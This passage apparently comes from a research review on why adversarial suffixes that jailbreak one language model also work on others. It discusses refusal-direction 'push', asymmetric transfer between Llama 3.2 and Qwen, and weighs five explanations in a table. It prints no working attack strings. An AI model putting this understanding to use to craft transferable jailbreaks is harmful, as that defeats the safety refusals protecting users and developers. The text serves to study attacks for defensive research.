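Suffix push was the strongest predictor on three of the four models, but on Vicuna the starting projection mattered more. This projection varied most between requests on Vicuna, which Ball and colleagues suggest could be why it fails to refuse some of them even without a suffix. The orthogonal shift had a smaller effect, positive on some models and negative on others. When tested alone, however, it was associated with success on all four, probably because suffixes that push hard away from refusal tend to move the activations in other directions too.

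How similar two requests were in meaning had little effect on how well a suffix made for one worked on the other. It explained at most 4.8% of the variance, on Qwen, and practically none on Vicuna. This agrees with the attention experiments, in which the request had little influence when the suffix was strong.

Push describes what successful suffixes do well, but it is very closely related to the outcome, because we would expect a suffix that makes a model stop refusing to weaken the model's internal sign of refusal. The regression doesn't explain why a suffix made to push one model should push another. It also doesn't explain most of the variation on Llama 3.2, the newest Llama model in the study.

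### Why transfer can be better in one direction

The last two rows of the table show that suffixes made on Llama 3.2 worked on Qwen more often than suffixes made on Qwen worked on Llama 3.2. For Llama 3.2 suffixes tested on Qwen, the three measures had much the same effects as they had for Qwen's own suffixes. In the other direction, none had a significant effect, but Ball and colleagues attribute this to the very small number of successes, so it isn't evidence that push doesn't matter on Llama 3.2.

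The simplest explanation is that Qwen is easier to attack. Of the four models, it was the most vulnerable to suffixes made for it, and Llama 3.2 was the least, so a suffix made for any of them has a better chance of working on Qwen.

The source model could matter as well. In the agent competitions, a resistant model filtered out weak attacks, which may explain the results there. That kind of selection is a less likely cause here, because Ball and colleagues did not limit their comparison to suffixes that had worked on their source. A search against a resistant model might still produce stronger suffixes. Something similar happened with handwritten digits. Szegedy and colleagues trained two simple classifiers of the same design with different settings. Pictures altered to fool the first classifier fooled the second 87.1% of the time. In the opposite direction the rate was 11.7%, barely above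 the 10% of unaltered pictures that the first classifier got wrong anyway. The pictures that transferred well had needed larger changes to fool their own classifier.

Neighbour similarity cannot explain why transfer differs by direction, because a pair of models has the same similarity in both directions. Angell and colleagues also averaged each pair's transfer scores over the two directions, so their results would not show a difference like the one between Llama and Qwen.

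### What each explanation predicts

These studies and the earlier transfer results suggest five reasons why a string might work on two models. The reasons lead to different predictions about where transfer should be best.

| Explanation | Transfer should be best between |
|---|---|
| Shared tokenizers | Models that split the string into the same tokens |
| Shared training data | Models that learned from much the same text, whether or not they refuse |
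| Distillation | A model and the one whose replies it learned from |
| Similar representations | Models that treat the same ordinary prompts as alike |
| Similar refusal training | Models that learned to refuse in the same way |

Shared tokenizers are the easiest to rule out as the main cause. Suffixes made for Vicuna also worked on commercial models with different tokenizers. Suffixes made for either the 7-billion or the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model failed on the other despite a common tokenizer, although many barely worked even on the model they were made for. Tokenization still matters somewhat, since Jain and colleagues stopped some suffixes from working by splitting the same text into different tokens.

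Shared training data could explain why strings transfer even when no refusal is involved. The nonsense phrases that Wallace and colleagues found for a small version of GPT-2 also worked on a larger version, and Melamed and colleagues' harmless evil twins, made on Vicuna, worked on Gemini Pro. For harmful answers, there is also a theoretical argument. In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) prove that a well-trained model will imitate harmful text in its training data. They also prove that safety training can't then make jailbreaks impossible, assuming it leaves the harmful answers in the model. If they are right, most large models contain harmful answers that a jailbreak could release, but this doesn't explain why the same string would work on two of them.

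The retrained Llama-3-8B is the hardest case for this explanation. It shared its source model's original training data, tokenizer and nearly all of its parameters, yet none of the old suffixes worked on it. Its developers had trained it specifically to resist suffixes, so a small amount of later training can stop suffixes from transferring even between models that are otherwise nearly the same.

Distillation explains the success on GPT-3.5 better than the success on PaLM-2, a model from another company that Vicuna was not trained to imitate. It also explains little about transfer between pairs such as Llama 3.2 and Qwen. It may increase transfer in some cases, as it did in Angell and colleagues' experiments, without being necessary for it.

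The representation explanation has the broadest support, but it may not fit the same retrained Llama model. Nobody seems to have measured how similar that model is to the original, though after such limited training one would expect the two to group harmless prompts in nearly the same way. If so, they are very similar models with no transfer between them, a combination Angell and colleagues did not find among their 20 models. The failed image jailbreaks may not fit either, because two models that started from identical parts but went through their training stages differently did not share a jailbreak image. However, their representations may have drifted apart during training, and that study did not use the neighbour measure.

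Similar refusal training can't be the general reason for transfer, because some strings transfer even when there is no refusal to overcome. The Llama 2 chat models are also evidence against it, since they come from one developer and one series. How strongly the target model refuses seems to matter more than whether it learned to refuse in the same way as the source model. Among the 13 open models that Meade and colleagues tested, suffixes transferred worst to those trained with preference optimization. Ball and colleagues found that suffixes transferred better to the model that was easier to jailbreak.

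Several of these causes could work together. Overlapping training data or distillation might give two models similar representations, so that a suffix that pushes one away from refusal also pushes the other. Whether the push is large enough to jailbreak the target would then depend on the target's safety training. Angell and colleagues measured similarity and Ball and colleagues measured the push, but neither measured both, so the link between them is still a guess.
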